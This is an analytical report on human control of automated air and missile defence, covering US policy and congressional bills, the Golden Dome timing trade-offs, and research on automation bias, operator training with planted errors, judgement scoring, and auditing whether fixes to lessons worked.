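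Supervised defence of bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" is exempt from senior review, and the ten missiles would be a clear case. The exemption also covers networked defence from elsewhere, so the launcher need not stand on the base it protects. Because the exemption requires supervision, it fits a mode in which an operator can veto engagements much better than an unattended automatic mode. It removes only the senior review, so the rule on human judgement and the requirements for testing still apply.

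### Has the Pentagon changed the rule?

The June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue a new edition. None appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known rule. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the policy may be secret. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, argued for building human control into the software instead of relying on better definitions.

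The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. It never uses the phrase "human judgment". A veto could meet its definition of controllability, and so might switching the system off after it has fired wrongly once. If the new directive replaced the old terms with the memorandum's, it would put less emphasis on what people decide before the weapon fires.

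The directive's requirement for human judgement has probably not been cancelled yet. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement. But the presidential memorandum five months later ordered an update of the directive, which implies that the directive was still in force. A department memo doesn't cancel a directive just by leaving out one of its phrases, although the omission may affect what officials choose to enforce.

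The directive's yearly reviews may matter more than this year's wording. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Revising joint doctrine takes up to 300 days, so doctrine writers could publish a text on automatic fire only weeks before the next review of the underlying policy.

### Congress and the new command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would put much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase that also appears in the title of a bill by a Democratic senator, Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act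 of 2026*. It also spells out what a system must include:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The records would help anyone reconstructing a wrong shot. The manual fail-safe would be hard to use in the middle of the ten-missile raid, because an operator who took control would again have only a few seconds for each track. The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include cases like the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that the systems work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

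The House committee's shorter version told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the detail to the department. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both bills partly as attempts by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

Congress had not settled the matter by 8 December 2026. That day the House committee released a bill that *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) called final, but *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that still differed. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. The Senate committee's list places no duty on the Pentagon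 until a bill becomes law.

Defense Secretary Hegseth also announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' separate drone efforts together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November calls for officials to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary should be able to delegate powers he already has if no law comes.

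The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would permit a similar command and give it a role in developing doctrine. An air defence crew could then receive guidance on automation from both its own service and the new headquarters. The mission in the November memo concerns building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems. It doesn't mention engagement authority, so it doesn't change who may order a Patriot battery to fire.

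### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy is close to the American rule in practice, because its test of "context-appropriate human involvement" is just as flexible. The British test is whether people are involved when the weapon identifies and attacks targets, whereas the American test is whether the design would allow them to be. A crew that left a well-designed system unattended in automatic mode would therefore be easier to fault under the British test. Britain has also opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law already governs these weapons.

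The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants new binding rules. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and on using autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on target type, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. Most automatic missile defence could continue under those rules, because the proposed limits resemble those in the order for one hour of automatic fire at ballistic missiles. It is debatable which rule applies to crewed aircraft, since a jet is an object with a person inside it. The American exemption for "materiel" targets is unclear for the same reason.

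Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to three for further consultations, but its resolutions aren't binding. A growing number of governments want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Many favour banning weapons that can't comply with the law of war and limiting the others. Missile defences would normally fall in the second group, so such a treaty would probably change the limits on automatic mode rather than ban it.

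### Golden Dome and the price of a pause

Golden Dome is the American programme to defend the US homeland against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $9.4 billion for it. The plans include orbiting interceptors that would strike a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is bright, comparatively slow and cannot be concealed among decoys. But a large solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes, and a liquid-fuel one for four or five.

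A simplified calculation shows what human approval would cost. Suppose the missile burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect it and estimate its course, and the interceptor travels at 4 kilometres a second. Then

reach = 4 × (180 − 45 − time to decide)

| Time to decide (seconds) | Reach of one interceptor (km) | Interceptors needed, compared with instant fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 1.0 times |
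| 15 | 480 | 1.3 times |
| 30 | 420 | 1.7 times |
| 60 | 300 | 3.2 times |

The last column is based on the area one interceptor can cover, which grows with the square of its reach. The calculation ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, so it understates how many more interceptors each second of delay would require. If 1,000 interceptors were enough when fired without delay, about 1,650 would be needed to give a person 30 seconds to decide. The decision to delegate to the machine could therefore be made when the budget is set, years before any commander writes a rule of engagement. But against a missile that burns for 240 seconds, a person could take a minute and the interceptor would still reach 540 kilometres.

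The case for a pause is that a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile in the first minutes of flight. Countries launch hundreds of rockets to orbit each year, and no country has ever launched an intercontinental missile attack. On an ordinary day, most alarms from even a very accurate classifier would therefore be false. Shooting down another government's peaceful rocket could start a war.

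Allowing the system to fire automatically only when it detects several launches at once can help, since space agencies rarely send up five rockets together. Requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor would be safer, though it takes up some of the few seconds available. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after sunlight on clouds misled its satellites, which would have been enough to meet a threshold of five launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be much larger.

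Waiting is also less risky when other defences remain. If the operator of an orbital interceptor holds fire at a single suspicious launch, ground-based interceptors may get another chance later in the flight, after the rocket's course has shown whether it is going into orbit. That is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval to fire at a lone launch in peacetime. In a large attack, those later defences could run out of interceptors, so the argument for firing early is stronger. The Senate draft's ban on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons would not cover a non-nuclear interceptor, so it would not settle when a person must approve the shot.

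### Attacks on satellites

Most threats to satellites allow more time than a missile raid does. A hostile satellite closing at one metre a second from 50 kilometres away takes about 14 hours to arrive. But a missile from the ground can reach low orbit in minutes, and a laser gives no warning.

Software can sensibly act alone when the action affects only the operator's own satellite. It can close a shutter over a camera as soon as it senses a laser, or change frequency when it detects jamming. If the "laser" was a reflection, the operator reopens the shutter and has lost a few pictures. A person, usually a senior one, should decide on actions that affect somebody else's satellite, such as jamming a suspected attacker in return, because operators may need days to find out whether there was an attack.

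The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover software that moves an unarmed warning satellite or an automatic cyberattack on the ground station that controls a suspected jammer. The Space Force would need to set limits on both outside the directive.

Mistakes are especially dangerous with missile-warning satellites, because governments also rely on them to detect a nuclear attack. A government that loses one to a solar storm may fear that an enemy disabled it to prepare for a strike. Automation on both sides could make this worse. If one satellite dodges another, the second satellite's software may classify the movement as an approach and respond, and several more responses could follow before officials on either side have discussed the first. Designers could allow each automatic response once and then require a person to authorise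 the next. A single dodge may be enough to avoid a collision, and waiting for authorisation gives officials on both sides time to call each other.

### How far to delegate

People who favour wider delegation can argue that an operator who presses "approve" ten times in 45 seconds, or once every 4.5 seconds, adds delay but very little judgement, and that people may die if the last three approvals come late. In their view, it is better for a commander to decide hours earlier, with good information, and let the machine carry out the decision. Machines are also sometimes right when crews are wrong, as the Vincennes's computer was about the airliner's altitude.

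This argument is persuasive for ballistic missiles and for closed airspace during a raid, where nearly everything the machine may shoot at is hostile, but it is much weaker elsewhere. A commander can't judge the odds in advance without knowing how often the system mislabels friendly aircraft in such airspace, and showing that the rate is very low can take thousands of test runs. The shortage of time is also partly a choice, because a force that buys launchers but no airborne radar leaves its operators 45 seconds instead of several minutes.

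The case for tighter control rests on the harm a mistaken shot can do beyond the loss of an aircraft. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weakening the directive's safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also said host countries might then restrict or withdraw American access to their bases and airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into firing. This is a serious objection to automatic fire, because an enemy could use a trick that works on one battery against every other battery with the same software. An operator who knows that a friendly jet is due has information that the enemy can't easily alter.

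Doubts about the technology's reliability support the same side. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough". But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. Much of air defence runs on fixed rules and specialised classifiers, whose reliability can't be judged from that of general-purpose models, so the force needs to test those systems directly.

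Requiring approval doesn't give operators more time to think, which is the main weakness of the case for tighter control. Whether operators really check a machine's proposals depends on their training and workload, and no operator can check ten tracks properly in 45 seconds. A rule that every shot needs approval would protect friendly aircraft on a quiet day but could leave a ship undefended in a raid.

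The air base could therefore normally require approval for each engagement, but let its commander switch to automatic fire for a set period, against ballistic missiles or inside airspace that friendly aircraft have left. The order should also name the person who ends automatic fire. If jets are due back at 22.40, that person needs to know by 22.30 and needs a way to reach every launcher.

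## Keeping human judgement effective: training, trust and workload

Requiring a person to approve each engagement protects the air base's survey drone only if that person sometimes refuses. The operator who accepted the false "hostile" label approved the shot without judging it. To judge a shot, an operator needs time to look, information that didn't come from the machine, knowledge of how the machine fails, and freedom to refuse.

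The operator at the air base had enough time to check the software's label, but the screen showed the same outdated map that the software used, so checking against it would only have confirmed the mistake. A call to the survey team would have been an independent check. Nobody had told the operator that the software ignores the map's date. If commanders punish people for letting a drone through but never for following the machine, accepting the label is the safer choice for the operator.

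### Patriot crews and unearned trust

The longest record of this problem comes from John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where tracks are more numerous and more ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

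After using that mode against Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the system, and then reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence. After the friendly-fire shootings of 2003, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is defending his own warning, and his account is an expert's testimony, not a controlled study, but he gave the warning 11 years before the shootings, which counts in its favour.

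The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct labels gives them less reason to check the next one. The Army made this worse by concentrating its training on what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". A crew that has only practised the steps for firing hasn't practised recognising when not to fire. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

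Crews also need to know what their orders will make the system do. Before Patriots shot down the American F/A-18, commanders had put launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. According to Hawley, as of 2017 the Army had not made the training much longer and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of error recurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

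### Similar machines in two services

The US Navy's Aegis can do much the same as the Army's Patriot, including firing unless a person stops it, but the Navy uses it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two services' approaches. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The study describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human.

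Neither approach prevented a disaster. In some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. The study's Navy example is the USS Vincennes, where it argues that the crew failed to recognise Aegis's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. The ship's tapes support a narrower claim. The computer held good data, but an operator had assigned the hostile label, and the crew misread or overlooked the data rather than rejecting correct advice.

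A 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the study warned sailors that their friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. It also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short. Sailors who followed the manual would have doubted the equipment but still relied on it when they had little time. They needed another source of information to act on their doubts.

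The comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer. Ships and land batteries face different traffic, and there have been too few shootings over several decades to estimate an error rate.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though its record is better than their own. In air defence, operators can shoot down a friendly jet if they trust the machine too much, or let a missile through if they trust it too little. Hawley warns about both errors, because an operator who intervenes too often during a mass attack can slow the defence until it fails.

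The largest experiment on this, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

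The authors conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. That is plausible, but switching answers after AI advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people went from a wrong answer to a right one. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

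That survey dates from 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 of the earlier respondents of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

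Military training may explain some of the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of practice answers right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the three years between the surveys are harder to adjust for.

The paper reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, but these figures may not measure rejection. They are supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent. The cadets completed about 1,180 of the easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so they received advice in about 519. The paper's total is 516, so it appears to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet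 who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested serving personnel more realistically, using a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust the AI's advice, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage, and features that explained the advice reduced the distrust. These decisions were about attacking, where holding back often means only a missed opportunity. If an air defence operator holds back, a missile may hit the base, so the same caution may not carry over.

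Time pressure may not always make people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Commanders should therefore find out whether their crews trust the machine too much or too little before ordering them to change how much they trust it.

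### Training people to disagree with the machine

Drills with planted machine errors teach operators to recognise wrong answers, and they matter more as the software improves. A 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues in the cadet study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

The air base's staff should plant several kinds of error on a training console that has no connection to a launcher. A friendly drone can be labelled "hostile" and an attack drone "friendly". The software can also fail to warn of a real threat, which would test for an error that the cadet experiment could not measure. Each planted error needs a clue that a careful operator could find, such as an old map date or a speed that doesn't match the label. Afterwards the instructor should show the crew that clue, because they won't learn where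 to look from a score alone.

People learn different things from reading about an AI teammate than from training with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) divided 60 people into three groups before a simulated surveillance mission. One group read documentation about the AI, another trained alongside it, and the third had no preparation. Those who trained with the AI worked out much of what the documents contained and experimented more, but felt they understood less about how it worked internally. The researchers recommend combining documents, structured training and free exploration.

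For the air base, that could mean a two-page list of the classifier's known errors, a morning of drills and an hour in which operators try to fool the classifier. The list should include test results. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

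Crews also need practice working without automation. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then made choices that stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues, who use the crash as a case in their CSET study, point out that automation leaves pilots fewer chances to practise the difficult flying they must do when it fails. An air defence crew could spend one session a month identifying recorded tracks with the software's labels hidden, because a crew that can't identify tracks unaided will also struggle to check the labels.

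Operators also need to practise refusing. On the Vincennes, an officer's warning that the aircraft might be civilian did not stop the shot. In a drill, an instructor playing the commander can press for a shot while the operator keeps reporting "not confirmed". The commander must respond to the operator's doubt before giving the order. In the debrief, instructors should judge a refusal by the evidence the operator had at the time, even if the track turns out to be hostile. Otherwise operators will learn that agreeing with the machine is the safest way to avoid blame.

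Operators should take short turns at the screen during a watch, because attention fades, but stay in the job for years, because expertise grows slowly. The base can test whether a turn is too long by planting some errors ten minutes into it and others after two hours. If operators catch far fewer of the later errors, the turn is too long.

### Certification after an update

An operator certified on one version of a classifier may have learned habits that do not suit the next. Tesla did little to address this problem when it updated the Autopilot software in two million cars in December 2023, after American regulators had investigated crashes involving the system. The update came with a written summary that drivers could skip and required no training or test, according to Kahn and colleagues. They recommend that organisations set standards for qualifying users and, where appropriate, requalifying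 them.

Crews need a new test after a classifier is retrained or a new rule for switching modes is introduced. Testing them after every small change, such as a new font, would take them away from their watch for little benefit. The test can be short if it concentrates on what changed. Twenty recordings that only the new model gets wrong, mixed with 60 ordinary tracks, would show whether the operator notices the new errors.

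A RAND report proposes AI certificates that airmen can build up over a career, according to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026). A general AI course could teach an operator what a confidence score means, but not that this month's classifier confuses survey drones with attack drones.

### Information the machine did not supply

There is only modest evidence that displaying uncertainty aids judgement. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which showing the AI's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not improve their performance. One likely reason is that a score of 0.55 gives an operator reason to doubt the label but no help in finding the right one. A more useful display would also show the evidence behind the label: "Hostile, 0.55. Outside all corridors; map 22 hours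 old. No transponder reply." The operator would then know to check the map.

People also tend to count the same evidence twice. If the software and the operator both call a track hostile because it is outside the corridors, they have made only one check. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) identifies two ways to improve such teams: matching people's trust to the AI's accuracy, and reducing the overlap between what the person and the AI know. It also finds that calibrating trust helps more where the AI is strong, so efforts to raise trust should concentrate on those cases.

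Adding a second operator can fail to prevent errors if both operators rely on the same AI label. Suppose each accepts a false label 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept it 4 per cent of the time. If both are responding to the label itself, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent, in which case the second operator adds no protection. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a flawed AI can cause such shared errors across a team and leave its members confident in a wrong answer.

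The base could give the second operator the camera picture and the flight schedule but hide the software's label until that person has recorded an opinion. This takes several seconds, so it suits a lone unidentified aircraft better than a raid. Software can free up time for such checks by clearing easy tracks. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, told Gosselin-Malo (2023), in *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root*, that forces may sometimes use AI to slow decisions down and think more carefully.

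### Measuring judgement

Scoring crews on how often they agree with the machine rewards them for approving everything, though it is tempting because the computer already records agreement. If a drill contained 190 correct proposals and ten planted errors, a crew that approved all 200 would score 100% for agreement and miss every error.

| Crew | Planted errors caught | Correct proposals rejected | Decisions that were right |
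|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Checks the proposals | 8 of 10 | 10 of 190 | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 190 of 190 | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The crew that approves everything gives the correct answer 95 per cent of the time without catching a single error. It even beats the crew that catches eight, because that crew also rejects ten good proposals. A fairer score takes both kinds of mistake as shares:

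judgement score = share of errors caught − share of correct proposals rejected

The crew that checks scores 80 − 5, or 75 points. A crew that approves everything or rejects everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin would average zero. The score weights the two shares equally, so a commander who fears a missed missile more than a wrong shot should look at them separately.

Ten planted errors are too few to grade one crew. A crew that catches eight could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. The staff should add up results over several months and keep them out of performance reports, because operators who expect to be graded on spotting planted errors will start rejecting good proposals to be safe. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes. That officer could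 also keep the scores.

Time per decision helps staff interpret operators' responses to planted errors. An operator who spends two seconds on every proposal, right or wrong, is probably not checking. One who usually takes three seconds but spends 12 on the planted errors has noticed something. Staff should count a correct refusal as a missed error if it comes after the missile has hit the friendly aircraft.

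Staff can use the same drill to set a workload limit by running it with five, ten and 20 tracks per operator and seeing where the score drops. The cadet experiment can't provide that limit for a crowded radar screen because participants saw one aircraft at a time.

### Will airmen trust AI agents?

In autumn 2026 the U.S. Air Force was debating trust in AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service's plans depend on airmen accepting these agents, and that acceptance will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

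In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, argued at a conference in September that operators must be able to trust their systems when drones leave them only seconds. Hiatt wants people to begin in the loop and eventually step outside it after starting the process. The technology chief of another defence technology firm warned that American defences would fall behind if they did not evolve with the threat. Their argument about speed is sound for drone swarms, but it doesn't establish that any particular system deserves trust.

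Political leaders had already taken opposite sides. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, favoured the machine over human operators (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Kendall also suggested that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and the new uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

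Simulations will help only if they also show airmen when to withhold trust. Even the best tool in the DASH 3 planning experiment produced some invalid plans, and somebody has to catch them. When an AI agent does the planning, that person may see only the finished plan, not the step that went wrong. Instructors should therefore plant errors in the middle of an agent's work, for example by giving it an outdated list of friendly aircraft, and check whether operators can trace a bad result to its source.

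The most useful proposal in this debate comes from an article in War on the Rocks, which argues that the Air Force should give operators guidance on when to rely on autonomy and who is responsible for what the system does, taking into account how much attention the operator can spare. The air base could base this guidance on its own drills. If, for example, operators catch eight in ten planted errors with six tracks on the screen but only three in ten with 15, the commander should add operators before the screen reaches 15 tracks. If none are available, the commander should rely on limits set in advance, because an operator's approval adds little protection at that workload.

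## Checking whether the lesson was learned

The air base now has a software warning, drills on false labels and a routine for loading its map, and its staff have marked the database entry "closed". A closed entry doesn't show whether other bases have the warning, or whether a crew would now notice an old map. Somebody has to measure what crews and equipment now do to find out.

Four measures cover most of what a commander needs to know.

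| Measure | At the air base | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from observation to change in the field | Days from the exercise until crews have the warning | It may leave out faults that nobody has fixed |
| Share of units that have the change | Bases running the new version, out of all that use the system | The missing bases may be the busiest |
| Rate at which the fault recurs | False "hostile" labels from an old map, per 1,000 friendly tracks | Crews may have stopped reporting them |
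| Result when staff plant the fault | Share of crews that notice an old map in a later exercise | Crews may be expecting it |

Suppose three faults took 30, 40 and 60 days to fix, and two more are still open after 400 days. The average for the three fixed faults is 43 days, but it leaves out the two slowest. The median for all five is 60 days, no matter when the last two are fixed. Staff should report the median and the fact that two of the five faults are still open.

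The share of units updated can also be misleading. If 18 of 20 bases have the new software but the other two handle half of all friendly drone flights, 90 per cent of bases are up to date, yet the warning protects only half the flights.

Nobody can measure how often a fault recurs if the lessons database discards repeat reports. The U.S. Navy's database did this in the early 1990s, according to GAO's *Military Training* (1995), an audit of the services' lessons programmes. A fault that crews reported 50 times looked the same as one they reported once. NATO recommends merging similar observations into a single lesson, which saves work and does little harm as long as the merged entry keeps the number of reports and their dates.

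Planting the fault is the best of the four methods, because staff don't have to wait for an accident or rely on crews to report one. Staff should test crews who weren't at the original exercise, give them no warning, and repeat the test a year later.

### Six errors, then two

Suppose the crew at the base wrongly identifies a friendly aircraft in six of 40 simulated raids before the fix, and in two of 40 after it. The error rate has dropped from 15 to 5 per cent, but these results alone do not establish that the fix cut errors by two-thirds.

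Fisher's exact test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the fix had made no difference. There were eight errors in 80 runs. If the fix did nothing, those eight could have fallen anywhere among the 80, and the chance that exactly two fell in the last 40 is

C(40,2) × C(40,6) ÷ C(80,8) ≈ 0.103

Here C(40,2) is the number of ways to pick two runs out of 40. Adding the chances of only one error in the last 40 runs (0.026) and of none (0.003) brings the chance of two or fewer to about 0.13. Doubling that, to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.26. A fix that did nothing would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in four. The usual standard is less than one in 20, so the base hasn't yet shown an improvement.

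It hasn't shown that the fix failed, either. The true change in the error rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of four. More runs would narrow that range, and if the two error rates stayed the same, the p-value would drop quickly.

| Runs before and after | Errors before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 6 and 2 | 0.26 |
| 80 and 80 | 12 and 4 | 0.06 |
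| 120 and 120 | 18 and 6 | 0.02 |

Chance can hide a real improvement as well as create the appearance of one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 15 to 5 per cent, the base needs about 160 runs in each group. It should choose the number beforehand, because staff who keep adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 will too often report an improvement that didn't happen.

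Planting the fault requires fewer runs, because every run then tests the fix. Suppose each run includes an old map, and crews fire on the friendly drone in 12 of 20 runs without the fix and 3 of 20 with it. The p-value is then about 0.008, with half as many runs. The result applies only to old maps, though, and the staff would still need ordinary raids to learn whether wrong identifications had fallen overall.

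Comparing the base's results before and after the fix can also mislead. The base made the fix because an exercise went badly, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Headquarters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which bases get the update first, then testing bases with and without it in the same month.

### What auditors have found

American auditors have complained about unlearned lessons for more than 40 years. *Lessons about Lessons* (Thomas and Schultz, 2015), a history of the US joint programme, begins with a 1979 audit that found that follow-up on exercise lessons was ineffective. GAO reported in 1986 that Army units at the National Training Center in California still had problems in many of the same areas as five years earlier. When fighting broke out in the Gulf, the Army tried to correct training problems that could lead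 to friendly fire. GAO's *Army Training* found that the Army had known about most of them for two years.

The 1995 audit is the most useful for air defence. One Air Force wing had recorded that radar systems identified friendly aircraft as hostile, which disrupted a strike mission. The lesson never reached the wing's parent command because the wing didn't know the command had a lessons programme. Another command held more than 4,000 lessons and received about one request a week for them. An Air Force report on the intervention in Somalia said that almost every problem there was already in the joint database, and that the same undesirable results kept recurring.

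GAO also found that regional commanders seldom used exercises to test whether earlier problems had gone away. Nobody required them to, and they had too little time to study old problems before planning the next exercise. The Joint Staff let senior officials close an item by deciding that the fix had worked. Under NATO's handbook, too, an expert's opinion is often enough to accept a fix. That may be adequate when the fix is adding a missing checklist, but no expert can tell by inspection whether a classifier's error rate has fallen from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

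The audit's example of success was the Army, which analysed friendly-fire incidents at its training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. According to the audit, incidents fell by more than half, but its summary dates the fall from the start of the plan, while its main text dates it from 1990, before the Army had finished collecting the data behind the plan. If the main text is right, some of the improvement came before the plan and had another cause. The audit gives a percentage without the number of incidents or mock battles, so nobody can apply Fisher's test to it.

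Repeated mistakes at a training centre also do not necessarily show that crews forgot what they learned. New soldiers arrive all the time, so a unit that made an error in 1985 may have had few members who made it in 1981. The Army had still failed to prepare the newer soldiers.

Later audits found some of the same habits. GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) examined how American forces recorded what they learned from training Ukrainian troops. A joint rule requires commands to enter observations in the shared database within 45 days, but only three of the 26 governing documents the auditors reviewed mentioned the importance of using it. The task force running much of the training in Germany entered nothing in the first three months of 2024. The auditors closely studied examples involving tanks, howitzers and armoured carriers, so the audit provides evidence about reporting habits but not about air defence.

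GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at 13 purchases by the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies, and found that none of the four even required staff to record lessons from buying AI. All four agreed to add this requirement.

These audits mostly check whether a programme follows its own rules. They rarely measure whether crews perform better, partly because the programmes don't collect the data needed to do so. By 2014 the joint database had more than 111,000 active users and 295,000 observations. Thomas and Schultz report these numbers as progress, but acknowledge that the programme's minimum standards, and the measures of how well it met them, were unfinished.

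### Why lessons stall

Staff turnover separates the people who saw a fault from the people who could test the fix. GAO's *Military Training* (1994) listed high turnover among the factors that made recurring training problems worse. Thirty years later, a new task force took over the training of Ukrainians every nine months, and each one rewrote the assessment form. The last version was probably the best, but analysts couldn't combine its results with the earlier ones. Likewise, an air base that changes its scoring with each new commander won't be able to collect 160 comparable runs.

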